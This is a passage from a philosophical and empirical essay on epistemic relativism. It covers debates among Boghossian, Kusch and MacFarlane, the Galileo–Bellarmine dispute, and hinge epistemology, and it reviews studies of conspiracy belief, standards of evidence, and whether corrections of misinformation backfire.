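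Kusch, in *Relativism in the Sociology of Scientific Knowledge Revisited*, denies that epistemic systems consist of general rules. He draws on Bloor and Barry Barnes, who, at Edinburgh, developed a relativist approach to the history of science. In their view, people learn from accepted examples and extend them by analogy, much as judges decide new cases by comparing them with old ones. Ana learned as a child to trust birth certificates and school reports, and she treats the agency's tables as the same kind of record. On this view, another community could extend the same examples differently, and there is no neutral standpoint from which to call either extension correct. If Kusch is right, Ana has no general rule that she must believe to be true. But she must still think that the tables resemble a birth certificate in the ways that matter, and she could wonder whether they do.

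### Criticism that is only a report

When Ana says that Ben's belief is unjustified, she is criticising him and implying that he ought to give it up. Under the second thesis, her remark becomes "Ben's belief is unjustified according to the system I accept". Ben can agree with that and keep his belief, just as an atheist can agree that missing Mass is a sin according to the Catholic Church. Boghossian concludes that the relativist is no longer talking about justification, only describing what various systems imply.

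Rosen answers that such a description can still matter to someone who accepts the system, because accepting a rule gives them a reason to follow it. Boghossian replies that this doesn't make the description a judgment about what anyone ought to believe. If I have reason to take an umbrella whenever it rains, "It is raining" also gives me a reason to act, but it is still only a remark about the weather. He also denies that accepting a rule always gives someone a reason to follow it, since a person who adopts a murderous rule has no reason to kill. Rosen's fallback is that people should at least be consistent, but Ana could be consistent by dropping her rule instead of following it.

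Kusch thinks the relativist should never have accepted the replacement. Ana's community supplies the examples and standards that make her remark possible, but she doesn't mention the community when she makes it. Someone who believes in absolute standards also judges by a system, and nobody insists that they name it every time they speak.

### Truth relative to an assessor

Crispin Wright suggested that relativists could do better by leaving Ana's remark as it is and making its truth relative instead. John MacFarlane has developed the most detailed theory of this kind. In his theory, two people can assess exactly the same claim and reach different verdicts, each correct by the standards of the person assessing it. This differs from the more familiar idea that a word's meaning depends on context. If I say a man of six foot three is tall and a basketball coach says he isn't, we may both be right,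 because I mean tall for a man and the coach means tall for a player. Once we realise we mean different things, we have nothing left to argue about.

| | If the meaning depends on the speaker's context | If truth is relative to the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| What Ana claims | Ben's belief is unjustified by Ana's standards | Ben's belief is unjustified |
| Her claim as Ana assesses it | True | True |
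| Her claim as Ben assesses it | True | False |
| Her old claim, if she later adopts Ben's standards | Still true | False, so she should take it back |

MacFarlane's main evidence comes from how people use the word "know". In one of his examples, reported by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone says he knows he has two dollars in his pocket, and a friend objects that he can't rule out the notes being counterfeit. If "know" worked like "tall", he could answer that he did know by the standards he was using when he spoke. Instead, he feels he has to defend his claim or withdraw it. This example is about how strict a standard should be. Ana and Ben disagree about what kind of thing counts as evidence at all, so the example supports relativism about their dispute only indirectly.

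Boghossian objects that relative truth would abolish disagreement. If Ana's remark is true by her standards and Ben's denial is true by his, the objection goes, they no more disagree than two people on the telephone, one saying it is hot in New York and the other that it isn't hot in Chicago. But a person can accept both weather reports, which isn't possible with Ana's remark and Ben's denial of it, whichever standards that person uses. So Ana and Ben do disagree in some sense, though perhaps not the one Ana wanted, since she hoped to show that Ben was wrong and not just wrong by her standards.

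Wright also thinks this kind of relativism fails. If judgments about particular beliefs are true only relative to a system's principles, then those principles can be true only relative to further principles, and so on forever. Kusch accepts the regress but thinks it is harmless. Today's judgments rest on inherited precedents, which rest on earlier ones, and nobody needs to trace them back to a beginning before using them. Kusch's answer explains how people come to have standards, but it will not satisfy Wright if he wants to know what makes those standards true.

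### Whether rival systems can be equally correct

The third thesis has its own problem. Ana's system includes the rule that official records justify belief in what they record, and Ben's includes its denial. If relativists are right that nothing is absolutely justified, Ana's rule is false and Ben's denial of it is true. His system is then more correct than hers on this point, which the third thesis rules out.

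Making truth relative seems to block this argument, although Boghossian thinks it doesn't help. Ana's rule would then be true by her standards and false by Ben's, instead of simply false. But Ana has to use her own standards to compare the two systems, and by those standards hers is better. Ben likewise finds that his is better. So the thesis that the systems are equally correct would be false for everyone who accepts either of them.

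Kusch replies that Boghossian is attacking a view relativists don't hold. Barnes and Bloor wrote in 1982 that they did not consider all beliefs equally true or equally false. They claimed that historians should look for the causes of every belief, including true ones. In his 2016 article, Kusch says all epistemic relativists share a more modest thesis, that nobody can show in a neutral way that one system is better than all the others. Seidel objects that this thesis concerns only what people can prove, so one system might still be the best. Kusch answers with a premise Boghossian accepts, that if absolute facts about justification existed, people ought to be able to form justified beliefs about them, at least roughly. If they can't, that is a reason to think there are no such facts.

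Kusch also suggests that a relativist can hold two perspectives and move between them. As someone with beliefs of her own, Ana finds her standards compelling and Ben's mistaken. As an observer of human communities, she sees that her upbringing happened to give her these standards, and that Ben's seem just as compelling to him. Kusch doesn't think the two perspectives have to fit together perfectly. But when Ana has to decide whether to vaccinate her child, she can't act on both. If she acts on her own standards, she treats the agency's records as good evidence, whatever she thinks as an observer. If the observer's view makes her less sure of those standards, she moves towards scepticism.

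### Shared rules and free starting beliefs

An epistemology can allow a great deal of disagreement and still have absolute rules. Subjective Bayesians hold that everyone must revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule but may start with any credences they like, as long as these fit together. Boghossian calls this "absolutist relativism" and compares it to table manners. Slurping noodles is rude in some countries and polite in others, but a single rule, to do as the locals do, explains both. None of his arguments against thoroughgoing relativism applies to subjective Bayesians, because they can believe their rule is simply true and use it to criticise people.

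In *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Bayes*, MacFarlane argues that this position delivers much of what relativists want. He asks how many cases a person needs to see before generalizing. One sample of copper may be enough to show its melting point, while ten patients are too few to show that a drug is safe. The right number depends on what one already believes about metals and drugs. MacFarlane thinks that any rule definite enough to settle such questions depends on beliefs about the world, and that the rules anyone could know by reflection alone are too vague to settle them. It is then natural to say that a person's justification depends on the beliefs they started with, and that Ben, given his starting beliefs, may be no less justified than Ana is, given hers.

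Boghossian answers that this gives up the best arguments for relativism. People were drawn to relativism because absolute rules seemed strange and impossible to know. Someone who admits to knowing one absolute rule can no longer make either objection, and needs a special reason for accepting only one. He also thinks the position counts far too many beliefs as reasonable. Suppose a man's starting credence that vaccines contain tracking devices is 0.999999. A laboratory finds none, a result 1,000 times more likely if there are none to find. His odds fall from about a million to one to about a thousand to one, so his credence is still 0.999. Ben, starting at 0.60, would drop to about 0.0015 on the same evidence, and a subjective Bayesian has to call both of them reasonable.

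The man would change his mind if he kept looking at the evidence. After a second independent result of the same strength his credence would be about 0.50, and after a third about 0.001. But this assumes he agrees about how likely the results would be if the devices existed. If he started out certain that laboratories would report nothing whether or not the devices existed, the likelihood ratio is 1 and no number of reports will change his credence. Under subjective Bayesianism, we can criticize people for responding to their evidence inconsistently, but not for holding a consistent outlook that was absurd from the beginning.

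### Whether the same evidence allows more than one answer

Permissivists allow less than this, and only within limits that apply to everyone. Their opponents defend the uniqueness thesis, the view that for any body of evidence and any claim, there is exactly one reasonable attitude to take.

Boghossian thinks uniqueness seems too strong, because some people are more cautious than others and a little variation seems harmless. In his example, Marco and Paolo have the same evidence but require different amounts of it before believing a claim. Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence makes a claim 92% probable, and that Marco's threshold for belief is 90% while Paolo's is 95%. Marco then believes the claim and Paolo suspends judgment. If both thresholds are reasonable, so are both attitudes. But then Marco could raise his threshold to 95% and reasonably drop the belief without learning anything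 new, which Boghossian finds puzzling. A defender of uniqueness could also point out that Marco and Paolo agree about the probability and differ only about when to call something a belief.

Roger White's *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005), which gave the debate its modern form, turns this sort of arbitrariness into an argument for uniqueness. Suppose a juror thinks the evidence makes it reasonable to believe the accused is guilty and equally reasonable to believe he is innocent. White asks what she would gain by studying the evidence instead of taking a pill that gives her one of the two beliefs at random. Either way her belief would be reasonable, and studying the evidence seems no more likely than the pill to lead her to the true one. White also finds it hard to see how the same evidence could support both a claim and its denial.

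Miriam Schoenfield replied in *Permission to Believe* (2014) that the juror uses her standards because she thinks they are the most likely to lead to the truth, so from her point of view the pill is a worse method. She can think this and still regard someone with slightly different standards as reasonable. Thomas Kelly has defended a more limited permissivism using a point from William James. People want to believe truths and to avoid errors, and can reasonably weigh these aims differently. This fits Marco and Paolo well, but White's juror less well. Caring more about avoiding error might give her a reason to suspend judgment, but not to switch from guilty to innocent.

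Permissivism is the only one of these positions that could allow Ben's belief without also allowing every consistent belief. Given everything he and Ana know between them, it might permit credences between 0.05 and 0.30 in the story of the hidden deaths and rule out his 0.78. Permissivists have no formula for such limits, so they have to argue about each case. But Ben may not need permissivism, because he and Ana have different evidence. Even someone who accepts uniqueness can say that each has reached the one reasonable conclusion from the evidence they have. Permissivism would matter only if they shared everything they knew, including the insurers' figures, and still disagreed.

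### The charge that relativism led to "post-truth" politics

Some writers blame academic relativism for political movements that seem indifferent to facts. In *Post-Truth* (2018), the philosopher Lee McIntyre traced part of the problem to postmodernism, a loose family of ideas in the humanities that includes suspicion of objective truth. The critic Michiko Kakutani made a similar case the same year in *The Death of Truth*. In their view, left-wing academics developed arguments against the authority of science, and right-wing campaigners later borrowed them.

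Some people have borrowed these ideas. Mike Cernovich, an American activist who promoted the Pizzagate story, told the *New Yorker* in 2016 that he had read postmodernist theory at college, and that if everything is a narrative, people need alternatives to the dominant one. The French sociologist Bruno Latour, who had spent years showing how scientists construct facts, worried in a 2004 essay that opponents of climate science were using arguments much like his own. But a few examples can't show that these ideas had much influence on what the public believes, and there is reason to doubt it. The tobacco company memo that Levy quotes, which treats doubt as a way to sell cigarettes, dates from 1969, before Barnes and Bloor had published their programme, so the company didn't need their theory to come up with the strategy.

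The people who believe false stories don't usually sound like relativists either. Edgar Welch went to the pizza restaurant because he thought there really were children inside. Ben thinks the hidden deaths happened and that Ana has been fooled, not that the story is true for him and false for her.

Defenders of the sociology of science add that their critics misread it. Sergio Sismondo, then editor of the journal *Social Studies of Science*, argued in a 2017 editorial that scientific knowledge takes equipment, skill, effort and ways of checking results. Saying that scientists could have built it differently therefore does not imply that anyone could easily replace it with a rumour. This is a fair defence of research into how scientists reach agreement, but a less convincing defence of the stronger thesis that no set of standards is more correct than any other, because someone who holds that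 view can call a rumour unjustified only by their own standards.

Relativism can also hurt the political causes it seems to help. MacFarlane reports that Boghossian thinks relativism is attractive partly because it seems to protect colonised peoples from having outsiders dismiss their beliefs. But if the powerful can't criticise the oppressed because each side has its own standards, the oppressed can't criticise the powerful either. This would also undermine Ben's complaint that the agency is lying, which he means to count against the agency by any standard.

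## Whether opposed worldviews have different basic standards of evidence

Relativism would be relevant to disinformation only if believers and sceptics used different basic rules for judging evidence. Hameleers and van der Meer (2025), in *The Implications of Epistemic Polarization and Factual Relativism for Misinformation Research*, suggest that opposed political camps may use different rules because they see the world through different frames, but they don't test this possibility.

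A derived principle follows from other principles together with beliefs about the world, while a basic one does not. "Believe the kitchen thermometer" is derived, because it follows from the principle of trusting instruments that have proved accurate and the belief that this one has. If the thermometer breaks, its owner can drop the derived principle without changing any basic one. Two people who disagree about a derived principle can check the belief it depends on, but there may be no such belief to check when they disagree about a basic principle.

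### Galileo and Bellarmine

Philosophers have used a dispute from the early seventeenth century to argue about this distinction. Galileo held that the earth moves around the sun. Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, a leading Catholic theologian, defended the older view that the sun moves around the earth, partly by quoting the Bible. In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), Richard Rorty argued that the two men had different "grids" for deciding what could count as evidence about the planets. We consider the Bible irrelevant to astronomy because we separate science from religion, but that separation took hold only later, so nobody could appeal to it at the time. Rorty thought this was the same kind of quarrel as the one between Lenin and the more moderate Kerensky in 1917.

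Boghossian denies that Galileo and Bellarmine differed over anything basic. Kusch, in *Epistemic Relativism and Pluralism*, sets out Boghossian's argument as a dilemma. Bellarmine used his eyes to tell whether it was cloudy, so he accepted that people may believe what they see. If he also had a basic rule of believing the Bible about the heavens, he would have trusted his eyes about clouds and the Bible about planets for no reason, and his system would have been arbitrary and therefore faulty. Boghossian thinks it more likely that Bellarmine trusted the Bible about the heavens because he believed there was ordinary evidence that it was the word of the Creator, who would know how the heavens move. In that case his rule was derived rather than basic, and anyone can ask whether the evidence for it was good.

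Markus Seidel adds two tests. Two sides' rules do not differ at the basic level if they are instances of a rule both sides share, or if each side derived its rule from a shared one. For example, "believe Plato" and "believe Aristotle" are both instances of "believe ancient philosophers". Seidel thinks believing the Bible and believing the best physics books both come from a rule of believing books that suitable experts have judged reliable.

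These tests may make basic differences too hard to find, since almost any two rules are instances of some shared rule if that rule is vague enough. Kusch presses this point with a rule he calls mystical perception, under which someone has some justification for believing what God seems to be telling them if the circumstances are suitable and they are not already a committed atheist. The philosopher William Alston defended such a rule, arguing that nobody can show mystical experience to be reliable without relying on it, but that the same is true of eyesight. Kusch doesn't accept the rule, but he thinks this argument makes a good case for calling it basic for Alston.

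Seidel answers that mystical and sensory experience are both kinds of perception. Kusch replies that it is unclear what perception would be without everything specific to the senses and to mysticism. One could appeal instead to the rule that people may believe what seems true to them. But someone who went from trusting only the senses to hearing God would still feel that their whole picture of knowledge had been overturned. Kusch seems right about this, since a shared rule does little to settle a dispute if it supports both sides equally.

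He also thinks that Boghossian and Seidel have the history wrong. According to the historians he relies on, Galileo believed that the Bible was the word of God and accepted it as evidence about nature too. The two men disagreed about how far this evidence reached when a claim about nature conflicted with a literal reading:

| Claim that conflicts with the Bible | Bellarmine | Galileo |
|---|---|---|
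| Someone has demonstrated it | Read the Bible figuratively | Read the Bible figuratively |
| Someone could demonstrate it, but nobody has | Reject the claim | Suspend judgment |
| Nobody could ever demonstrate it | Reject the claim | Reject the claim |

Galileo admitted that nobody had yet demonstrated that the earth moves, and asked the Church to wait. Bellarmine would allow the theory only as a useful fiction. He probably also thought that the question could never be settled by demonstration, and both men accepted that the Bible should be followed on such questions.

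Vanrie and Van Dyck (2021), in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Galileo*, point out that Bellarmine did not reject the telescope. He looked through one himself and asked the Jesuit astronomers in Rome for their opinion. On their account, Bellarmine and Galileo shared their principles but disagreed about which should prevail in the unforeseen situation the telescope had created. They think both ways of proceeding were equally rational, and that there is no absolute fact about which was more rational. This claim is much weaker than the relativism Boghossian attacks, and closer to permissivism, because it allows for many other absolute facts about evidence.

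Kusch goes further and doubts that anyone can sort Bellarmine's principles into basic and derived ones. Bellarmine's views about astronomy, proof, common sense and the early Christian writers supported one another, and he could start from different views depending on whom he was arguing with. Kusch therefore proposes a different test, on which two systems differ fundamentally if it is hard to imagine a rational defender of one convincing a rational defender of the other, and if changing sides would feel like a revolution in thought.

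This test makes fundamental differences easier to find, but less follows from them. A detective who is wrong about the time of death, the weapon and the motive may use each mistake to explain away clues that count against the others. She would be very hard to convince, even though she uses the same rules of evidence as her colleagues. Kusch also concedes that some principles may lie nearer the centre of a web than others. Boghossian could then say that the Bible was further from the centre of Bellarmine's web than eyesight was, but he would have to change his definition of a fundamental difference.

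### Ben's distrust of the agency

In the relativist's example, Ben refuses to believe what institutions say about themselves and has no further reason for refusing. But the Ben who believes in the hidden deaths distrusts the agency because he thinks it has a motive to deceive and has deceived people before. Ana would also doubt a source with that motive and record, so Ben's rule of disbelieving the agency seems to derive from a rule they share.

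We can test whether Ben's distrust is derived by considering how he would react if the agency admitted the deaths. If he had a basic rule against counting its statements as evidence, the admission would mean nothing to him, but he would surely treat it as proof. He could explain that people seldom lie to make themselves look bad, an ordinary principle that courts also use. Similarly, if the agency recalled a contaminated cough syrup and Ben threw his bottle away, he would need a reason for believing the agency about syrup but not about vaccines, just as Bellarmine needed one for treating clouds and planets differently. His reason would probably concern the agency's motives, and Ana could dispute it.

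Distrust of this kind can be well founded. Baurmann and Cohnitz, in *Trust No One*, recall that before Edward Snowden leaked classified documents in 2013, many people would have dismissed the claim that America's National Security Agency was spying on them as a conspiracy theory. The documents confirmed the claim. Someone who then trusts the agency's denials less has learned something about the agency without changing their standards of evidence. *Some problems with particularism* makes a similar point about experts. A system that works well gives credentials and official positions only to reliable judges, but one that works badly may give them to other people. Ana and Ben can agree about this and still disagree about which kind of system appointed the agency's staff.

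### Deep disagreement and hinges

Even a derived rule can be so firmly fixed that argument seems useless. In a 1985 essay, the philosopher Robert Fogelin used the term "deep disagreement" for disputes that people cannot settle by giving reasons. He argued that reasons work only between people who already share many beliefs and ways of settling questions. When a dispute comes from a clash between underlying principles, only other kinds of persuasion are left. One of his examples was abortion, where the two sides may agree about the biology and still disagree about the moral status of a fetus. Neighbours may quarrel bitterly for years over a boundary, but their disagreement is not deep if a surveyor could settle it.

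Fogelin drew on *On Certainty*, a collection of Ludwig Wittgenstein's last notes. Wittgenstein observed that people can doubt or check one thing only while they leave others unquestioned. A historian dating a letter, for example, takes for granted that the earth existed a hundred years ago. Wittgenstein compared such certainties to hinges: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put" (quoted in Ashton 2021, *Extended Rationality & Epistemic Relativism*). If two groups had different hinges, they might well have different basic standards of evidence.

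Some philosophers who have developed this idea resist the relativist conclusion. Annalisa Coliva holds that seeing a cup on the table justifies believing that the cup is there only if the person assumes that there is an external world. Nobody can justify this assumption, and nobody needs to, because it helps make reasoning about evidence possible, much as the rules of chess make its moves possible. Coliva thinks all human beings share one system of such assumptions. Ashton replies that Coliva has not ruled out other systems, and that relativists usually start from differences between systems that people have actually used. Duncan Pritchard argues that each person's hinges express the same general commitment to not being radically mistaken about the world. Since everyone shares this commitment and many ordinary beliefs, people with different hinges have some common ground. Their hinges may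 also shift as their other beliefs change.

Some conspiracy beliefs look like hinges because no evidence seems to change them. Cardiff University's *Conspiracy theories and their epistemology* gives belief in a flat earth as an example. Photographs from space count against it, but someone who also believes that powerful conspirators are hiding the earth's true shape will expect such photographs.

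A belief can resist evidence without being a hinge, though. Ben could stop believing that the agency was hiding deaths and still weigh evidence about vaccines, used cars and everything else, but he couldn't weigh evidence about anything if he stopped believing that the world existed yesterday. He also has reasons for his belief in the hidden deaths and may remember when he came to hold it, whereas people don't usually have reasons for thinking they have hands. Coliva's account of basic practices gives the same result. A practice is basic if other practices depend on it and it depends on none of them. Perception is basic, but astrology isn't, because astrologers have to see the stars before they can interpret them. Ben's belief likewise depended on hearing the podcast, remembering past scandals and inferring that the agency was lying again.

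### How believers argue

A belief could still work as a hinge within a single activity, and QAnon is a good example. Its followers study posts by "Q", an anonymous writer who claimed to be an insider in the first Trump administration. The people who research these posts call themselves Bakers, and Marwick and Partin (2020), in *The Construction of Alternative Facts*, call them "scientistic selves". From fieldwork on the message board 8chan, Marwick and Partin concluded that this research, or "baking", is a collective way of making knowledge, with systematic research programmes whose results the Bakers prefer to news reports. The Bakers also have their own canon and, according to Marwick and Partin's *Constructing Alternative Facts*, reject readings that contradict it.

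Bakers have to assume that Q is a real insider, since few people would spend time decoding posts they thought were a hoax. But they can give up baking and still reason about everything else. Many followers also thought their trust in Q needed support, so they collected "Q proofs", such as apparent matches between a post and a later tweet by Trump. These were bad evidence, because anyone who searches enough vague phrases will find some matches by chance. Still, a writer who really did keep predicting a president's words would probably have inside knowledge, so the Bakers were misapplying a sound principle.

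Other believers accuse scientists of betraying standards that both groups accept. Harambam and Aupers (2015), in *Contesting epistemic authority*, interviewed 20 people active in the Dutch conspiracy scene. The interviewees called themselves sceptics and said they supported the scientific search for accurate knowledge. They complained that scientists had become dogmatic and dismissed telepathy and hands-on healing without research because neither fitted with materialism. They also thought that scientists served vested interests and ignored what ordinary people know. Refusing to look at evidence would violate scientists' own standards, but psychologists have been running experiments on telepathy since at least the 1930s, so the complaint about telepathy is factually wrong.

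A few of these people may differ from scientists over a more basic standard of evidence. Harambam and Aupers recruited three of them at a performance by the British conspiracy theorist David Icke. *From the unbelievable to the undeniable* (2021) examines how Icke makes his theories plausible by drawing on personal experience and tradition as well as science and social theory. A listener who thinks spiritual experience is a direct source of knowledge, without needing other evidence that it is reliable, has something like Alston's basic rule. Believing Ben's story about the agency doesn't require such a rule, and neither does believing most false stories about elections or vaccines.

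The American conservatives Tripodi studied believed in the Bible, as Bellarmine did, but when they followed the news they mainly drew on it for a way of reading. She spent eight months among Republicans in two Virginia cities, according to CJR, a magazine about journalism. Her *Searching for Alternative Facts* describes a pastor who urged his Bible study group to read a new tax bill for themselves instead of relying on the coverage. A congressional aide told her that he tried to hear or read a speech before he looked at any reports about it. Historians give their students much the same advice. Her subjects also complained that journalists twisted Trump's words, which anyone can check by comparing the reports with the transcripts.

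Similar standards seem to lie behind a much angrier dispute in Hungary. In *The Truth Always Comes Out*, Szebeni (2024) analysed how Hungarian Facebook users argued about Bucha, the Ukrainian town where Russian forces killed hundreds of civilians in 2022. Szebeni writes of "competing epistemologies", but the commenters appealed to history, the political situation, the authority of sources and who was able to act. People can disagree about all of these and still agree that they matter. Szebeni also argues that in more authoritarian countries, trust in institutions can make people believe disinformation as readily as distrust can. Ana may therefore do well to believe official sources, while a Hungarian who follows the same rule may be misled.

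Kusch's picture of a web fits some of these cases. *Conspiracy theories as engines of connection for enriched public debates* (Dorthe, 2025) draws on fieldwork in four countries on fears about Covid vaccines and "chemtrails", the chemicals that some people believe aircraft spray. The two theories tend to reinforce each other, and people connect their factual claims with values, fears and hopes. Someone who gave up one belief might have to rethink several more. This helps explain why believers rarely change their minds, but it doesn't show that they use different rules of evidence.

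### What people say about their own standards

Surveys cover far more people than fieldwork can. Garrett and Weeks (2017), in *Epistemic beliefs’ role in promoting misperceptions and conspiracist ideation*, wrote three scales to measure how Americans think they know things. They tried 20 statements on a national sample of 510 people and kept four for each scale:

| Faith in intuition | Need for evidence | Truth is political |
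|---|---|---|
| I trust my gut to tell me what's true and what's not | Evidence is more important than whether something feels true | Facts are dictated by those in power |
| I trust my initial feelings about the facts | A hunch needs to be confirmed with data | What counts as truth is defined by power |
| My initial impressions are almost always right | I trust the facts, not my instincts, to tell me what is true | Scientific conclusions are shaped by politics |
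| I can often sense whether a claim is true without being able to say why (paraphrased) | I need to be able to justify my beliefs with evidence | "Facts" depend on their political context |

In October 2016, Garrett and Weeks used three scales to measure how much 630 people trusted their intuition, valued evidence and thought truth was political. The same people judged seven conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the moon landings took place in a film studio. Religious fundamentalism, political identity and education together explained 22% of the variation in belief in these theories. Adding the three scales raised this to 42%. People who trusted their intuition or thought truth was political believed the theories more, and people who valued evidence believed them less.

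The scales explained much less about people's beliefs on particular political and scientific questions. In a separate survey, Garrett and Weeks measured standards of evidence in September 2016 and beliefs about four issues in November. In the table below, a positive number means that people who scored higher held more accurate beliefs, after allowing for the other measures. The numbers run roughly from −1 to 1.

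| | Humans affect the climate | Most Muslims oppose violence against the West | Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction | Vaccines do not cause autism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith in intuition | no clear effect | no clear effect | −0.10 | no clear effect |
| Need for evidence | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Truth is political | −0.12 | −0.20 | no clear effect | −0.17 |
| Conservatism | −0.36 | −0.30 | −0.28 | no clear effect |
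| Variation added by the three scales | 3% | 6% | 4% | 6% |

Conservatives who valued evidence were no less accurate about the climate than other conservatives. They should have been less accurate if people used their standards only to defend their own side. Conservatism changed the effect of a scale on an issue to a statistically significant degree in only two of 12 tests, and neither concerned the climate or vaccines.

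The results give little support to the idea that political camps have different standards of evidence. Being a Republican had a correlation of only 0.08 with faith in intuition and no clear correlation with need for evidence. Its correlation with "truth is political" was 0.19, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation between people. Most respondents seem to value both evidence and intuition and differ in how much weight they give each, rather than dividing into two groups. On a five-point scale, the average was 3.74 for need for evidence and 3.28 for faith in intuition, both above the midpoint.

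Four years later, the political differences may have been larger. After the 2020 election, Young, Maloney and colleagues (*I feel it in my gut*, 2022) used two of the scales in a national survey of 475 adults under 50 and 1,304 older adults. Republicans and conservatives were more likely to reject evidence, and people who liked Trump were more likely to value intuition. But in both age groups, the average person again agreed with both sets of statements.

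Several of the statements are also beliefs about the world that could lead someone to adopt a standard of evidence. "My initial impressions are almost always right" is a claim about a track record. A person who believes it has an ordinary reason to trust their gut, even if they are wrong about how often it has been right. "Scientific conclusions are shaped by politics" is true of some research, and someone who has read the tobacco companies' memos might agree with it on excellent evidence. Ben would probably agree that those in power dictate the facts, but he would mean that the agency decides what the public hears, which implies that there are real facts for it to hide. *Post-truth epistemic beliefs rooted in the Dark Factor of Personality* describes a further difficulty, though in another context. Psychologists distinguish people who see only a variety of opinions from people with a more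 sophisticated view, who think knowledge has both subjective and objective elements. People in either group might agree that facts depend on their political context.

This ambiguity makes the jump from 22% to 42% less impressive. Anyone who believes that American agencies created AIDS and covered it up already thinks that powerful people decide what counts as fact. The conspiracy questions also came first, so some respondents may have chosen their standards to fit the answers they had just given. Garrett and Weeks think this unlikely, because nobody had told respondents that their answers were wrong, but they recommend repeating the survey in the opposite order.

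Distrust would explain many of the same results. *Belief in science-related conspiracy theories is not just a matter of knowledge* reports that, among several attitudes to science, lack of trust in scientists contributed most to such beliefs, and more than lack of scientific knowledge did. Ana and Ben also differ in how much they trust scientists, though they both want evidence.

### Believing that truth is personal

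Some people say that truth varies from person to person. In *Misperceptions in a post-truth world* (2023), Julia Aspernäs, Arvid Erlandsson and Artur Nilsson distinguished two versions of this idea. Subjectivists think truth is personal, while cultural relativists think it depends on the society. A cultural relativist would agree with one of the survey statements, which Galaxus translates as "A statement can be true in one culture and not in another."

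Researchers surveyed 1,005 people in Sweden and 417 in the UK. Subjectivists were more likely to believe conspiracy theories and to find deep meaning in impressive-sounding nonsense. DocCheck reports that these links remained after the researchers controlled for analytic thinking and political orientation. The results for cultural relativists were weaker and not all in the same direction. *The role of truth relativist and realist views in bullshit receptivity* (Aspernäs, Nilsson and Erlandsson, 2025) reports the same links with subjectivism, along with evidence about who passes misinformation on.

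Goldstein (2023) draws a stronger conclusion in his title, *Postmodern epistemological relativism found to be destructive*, than the study allows, though he notes in the text that it did not investigate causes. Aspernäs says the same in a statement from Linköping University (2023). Believing that truth is personal might make people less careful about evidence, or people who already believe things that experts reject might find that idea a convenient defence.

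Subjectivism correlated with dogmatism in the British survey, which surprised the researchers. This suggests that many subjectivists don't apply the idea consistently, because a person who thought that everyone really had their own truth would have little reason to be dogmatic about theirs. Some of these people may mean only that they trust their own judgment more than anyone else's. They could then believe that the agency really is hiding deaths, whatever other people think.

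### Stating a standard and using it

The surveys record which standards people claim to have, and people are not always good judges of how they think. Someone who says in a survey that he trusts his gut may still compare three quotes before having his roof repaired. Tripodi notes that her subjects may not have gone back to the original speeches they said they relied on. *Lay epistemology and the Populist's playbook* (Young, Molokach and Oittinen, 2024) suggests that when populist leaders praise instinct, their supporters may start to rely on it more or may only report that they do.

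People can also share a stated standard but apply it differently. The Bakers and the reporters they despise would both say that claims need evidence. To find out whether such people use different standards in practice, researchers would have to watch them judge cases where the stated standard supports one conclusion and their loyalties favor another.

Suppose Ben says that when people accuse an institution of harming them, he believes them over the institution. A researcher could show him statements from listeners that the podcast doctor's vitamin treatment made them ill, along with the doctor's denial. If Ben sides with the doctor and can't point to any relevant difference between the cases, trust in the doctor explains his judgment better than the rule does. If he sides with the listeners, the researcher could ask him why. He might answer that people usually know what happened to their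 own bodies. The rule would then be derived from that belief, and the researcher could use medical records to show him how often such people are mistaken about the cause. But if he had no further reason for the rule, and kept to it however often such people turned out to be wrong, it would be a good candidate for a basic standard that Ana does not share.

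## Whether evidence changes minds across worldviews

Researchers can also study people's standards by giving them evidence and measuring what they believe afterwards. If worldviews were closed systems, each with its own basic rules, the same evidence should persuade people in one system but leave those in another unmoved, or even move their beliefs in the opposite direction. Ben would read life insurers' figures that show no unexplained deaths and be as sure as ever that the agency was hiding some. For several years, many researchers and journalists thought people did behave like this on political questions.

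### The rise and fall of backfire

The idea that corrections can backfire came largely from *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010). In 2005, 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock news article in which President Bush defended the Iraq war. A randomly chosen group also read that an official report had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. Among students who weren't conservative, 13% of those who read this correction agreed that Iraq had had such weapons, compared with 22% of those who didn't. Among conservatives, 64% of those who read it agreed, compared with 32% of those who didn't. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect, and suggested that people argue so hard against unwelcome news that they end up with more reasons for their old view. A correction about whether Bush's tax cuts had raised government revenue also seemed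 to backfire. Among conservatives, 67% of those who read it agreed that the cuts had raised revenue, compared with 36% of those who didn't.

Nyhan and Reifler doubted that distrust of the media could explain this, because readers who distrusted the article should have ignored it. When the researchers attributed later articles to either the *New York Times* or Fox News, they found no clear difference between the two.

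The Iraq result rested on 33 conservatives, so a handful of students could have produced it. The question was also odd, because it asked whether Iraq had large stockpiles that Saddam Hussein hid or destroyed just before American forces arrived. A student who was sure the weapons existed, and had just read that nobody found them, had some reason to conclude that Saddam had hidden them. The voter who expected her candidate to win made a similar inference when she concluded from his loss that someone stole the election. A few months later, Nyhan and Reifler repeated the experiment with new students, a simpler question and a different article. This time the correction made conservatives more likely to accept that Iraq had no such weapons. Nyhan and Reifler thought the wording might be responsible, but also noted that the Bush administration had by then moved away from weapons as its reason for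 the war.

Larger studies mostly failed to find backfire. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) tested corrections on 52 divisive issues, where backfire should have been easiest to find, with more than 10,100 participants. The final version of the paper reported that no correction produced it. An early draft had reported backfire only on the Iraq question, and the effect disappeared when they worded the question more simply. They told Poynter (2016), an American journalism institute, that people across the political spectrum had moved at least part of the way towards the facts. People were still especially willing to accept a correction that contradicted the other political side.

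In *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021), Porter and Wood tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. On a five-point scale, the fact-checks reduced belief in the false claims by at least 0.59 points on average, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. Seeing the false claims alone raised belief in them by less than 0.07 points. These countries differ widely in their politics and media, so the results are unlikely to be peculiar to American volunteers.

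Researchers still disagree about how effective corrections are on scientific subjects. *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026) answers critics who said an earlier review had led other researchers to believe corrections were useless. It describes the effect of corrections as small but significant, and denies that the review ever suggested they had none.

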